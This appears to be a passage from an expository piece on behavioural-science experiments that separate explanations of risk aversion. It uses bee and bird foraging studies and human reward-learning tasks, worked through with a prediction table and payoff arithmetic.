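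Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped them find the goal. In a later experiment, five of 40 people given this instruction found it, compared with four of 39 told to watch the pen. A well-controlled quantity barely changes, so an observer has little to notice. According to an article in The Psychologist, if control works, there will be no reliable statistical relationship between what a person perceives and what the person does. An experimenter who looks only for correlations could therefore miss what the subject cares about.

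Jones and colleagues tried the test on 14 honey bees trained to feed from an orange dot. They put a fan beside the dot and moved it between three positions over nine trials. Thirteen bees reached the sugar every time, mostly by flying straight into the wind after trying other approaches. The researchers concluded that the bees were controlling their distance from the food. But the wind disturbed both the bees' approach to the dot and their access to the sugar at once, so the experiment could not show which one they were controlling. Moving the sugar away from the dot would have separated the two.

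The remaining bee landed in still air but never in the wind. By the rule of the test, it was not controlling its distance from the food. But a subject has to be able to cancel a disturbance for the rule to apply, and this bee may have been too weak a flier.

In a risk experiment where both options give three seeds on average, a bird can't make up for lost food by switching between them, because its average intake stays the same. To test whether the bird controls its intake, the experimenter has to leave it another way to get food, such as making more visits.

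The choice between the options can still reveal a target. Suppose a bird needs 36 seeds and has ten visits left. If the experimenter gave it six free seeds, it could reach 36 from the safe source alone, so it should stop gambling at once. If it needed only 30 and the experimenter took six away, it should start gambling. A bird that just wants as many seeds as possible has no reason to respond to either change. Powers's test therefore works better for subjects that want enough of something than for subjects that always want more.

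### Five explanations and their predictions

The table compares the checks for an experiment with even odds and equal averages. It assumes that false beliefs and the hot stove effect have made subjects too cautious, and that searching for information has made them take the risky option more often. Every row after the first shows what should happen to the number of risky choices.

| Change to the experiment | Mistaken belief | Hot stove effect | Search for information | Another currency | Real taste for safety |
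|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same prize at stated odds, without feedback | Indifferent below 50% | Below 50% for subjects that gave up early | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Give everyone the same balanced evidence | Rise, unless the subject learns in a biased way | Rise | Fall | No change | No change |
| Shorten the horizon, with knowledge held equal | No change | No change | Fall | Depends on the target | No change |
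| Change the threshold, delay or accumulation after identical training | No change | No change | No change | Shift in the direction the currency predicts | Little or no change |
| Take away some earnings | No change | No change | No change | Shift that helps to reach the target | Little or no change |

Mistaken belief and the hot stove effect have almost the same predictions, because the hot stove effect is one way to acquire a mistaken belief. To separate them, an experimenter can let one group choose its own training trials and assign the same number of trials to another group at random. With even odds, good and bad luck should balance out across the second group, so only the first group should lean towards pessimism.

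If the subject has a real taste for safety, its choices should change little or not at all in any row. So an experimenter who sees no change may have found such a taste, or may have run weak versions of all the checks. Better evidence comes from altering something that should affect choices based on that taste, such as by reducing the spread of payoffs.

### Twenty cents or a gamble

The experiment by Niv and colleagues that linked risk taking to unequal learning rates shows how the checks work together. According to *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, people chose between a cue that always paid 20 cents and one that paid 40 cents or nothing with equal chance. Other trials paired the gamble with a cue that always paid 40 cents or one that always paid nothing, or paired two cues with certain payoffs. On forced trials, people saw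 only one cue.

Suppose a group chooses the gamble over a certain 20 cents only 35% of the time. If the same people nearly always choose 40 cents over 20, they have learned those cues and want the money. A search for information would have made them gamble more, so it can't explain why they gamble so little.

The hot stove effect is also unlikely to explain much. A person who has stopped choosing the gamble when the alternative is 20 cents will still choose it when the alternative is sure to pay nothing. The person therefore keeps seeing the gamble's outcomes, both on those trials and on the forced ones.

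The caution could come from a target of 20 cents per choice. As with the card gamble, offering a slightly smaller certain payment, such as 19 cents, would show whether it does.

The remaining explanations are biased learning and a taste for safety. One participant might value money in proportion to its amount but learn three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones. Her estimate of the gamble's value would settle at (40 + 3 × 0)/4 = 10 cents. Another might know the odds and have a square-root utility, so his certainty equivalent would also be 10 cents. Both would take the certain 20 cents, and more evidence, a shorter horizon or a different target would not change either choice.

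Stating the odds would distinguish the two participants. If the alternative is a stated chance of the same 40 cents, the first participant should be indifferent when that chance is 25%, and the second when it is 50%. Even if people's neglect of learned values moved the first participant's answer halfway to 50%, it would be only 37.5%, still below the second participant's.

Researchers have mostly compared how well models fit, and the results conflict. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* reports that unequal learning rates explained the choices in Niv's experiment better than a curved utility function. In *Striatal GABA levels correlate with risk sensitivity in monetary loss*, the utility model did better. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2021) combined both in one model. The simulations in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via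 normalized reinforcement learning* produced the same variety of risk preferences by changing how the learner registers the size of a reward, without unequal rates or a separate taste for risk.

An experimenter can also tell the two participants apart without stating any odds, so the next check is suitable for animals. Suppose the gamble now pays 10 or 30 cents, and the certain option pays 16. The biased learner's estimate settles at (30 + 3 × 10)/4 = 15 cents, so she takes the 16. The square-root participant's certainty equivalent is 18.7 cents, so he gambles. Halving the spread halves the learner's risk premium, from 10 cents to 5, but reduces his from 10 cents to 1.3. With any smooth utility curve, the premium for a small gamble is roughly proportional to the square of the spread.

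But a taste for safety need not follow a smooth curve. Suppose a third participant knows the odds, compares every payoff with 20 cents, and minds a shortfall three times as much as she enjoys an equal surplus. To her, the original gamble is worth 13.3 cents and the narrower one 16.7 cents. A learner who responds twice as strongly to bad surprises as to good ones would settle on the same values. Changing the spread doesn't distinguish these two participants, and neither does providing more evidence, shortening the horizon or moving a target.

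For people, stated odds would also distinguish the two participants, since the learner would be indifferent at a chance of one in three and the other at one in two. A bird is harder to test because it has to learn the odds. The experimenter could teach it that a colour signals an even chance of food, but a bird that learns too much from bad surprises would undervalue the colour as well as the risky source. Great apes can judge the contents of a transparent jar by eye, so an ape could choose between a source it has learned about and a draw from a jar with visible odds. To settle the question for a junco, an experimenter would have to find a way to show it the odds without training.
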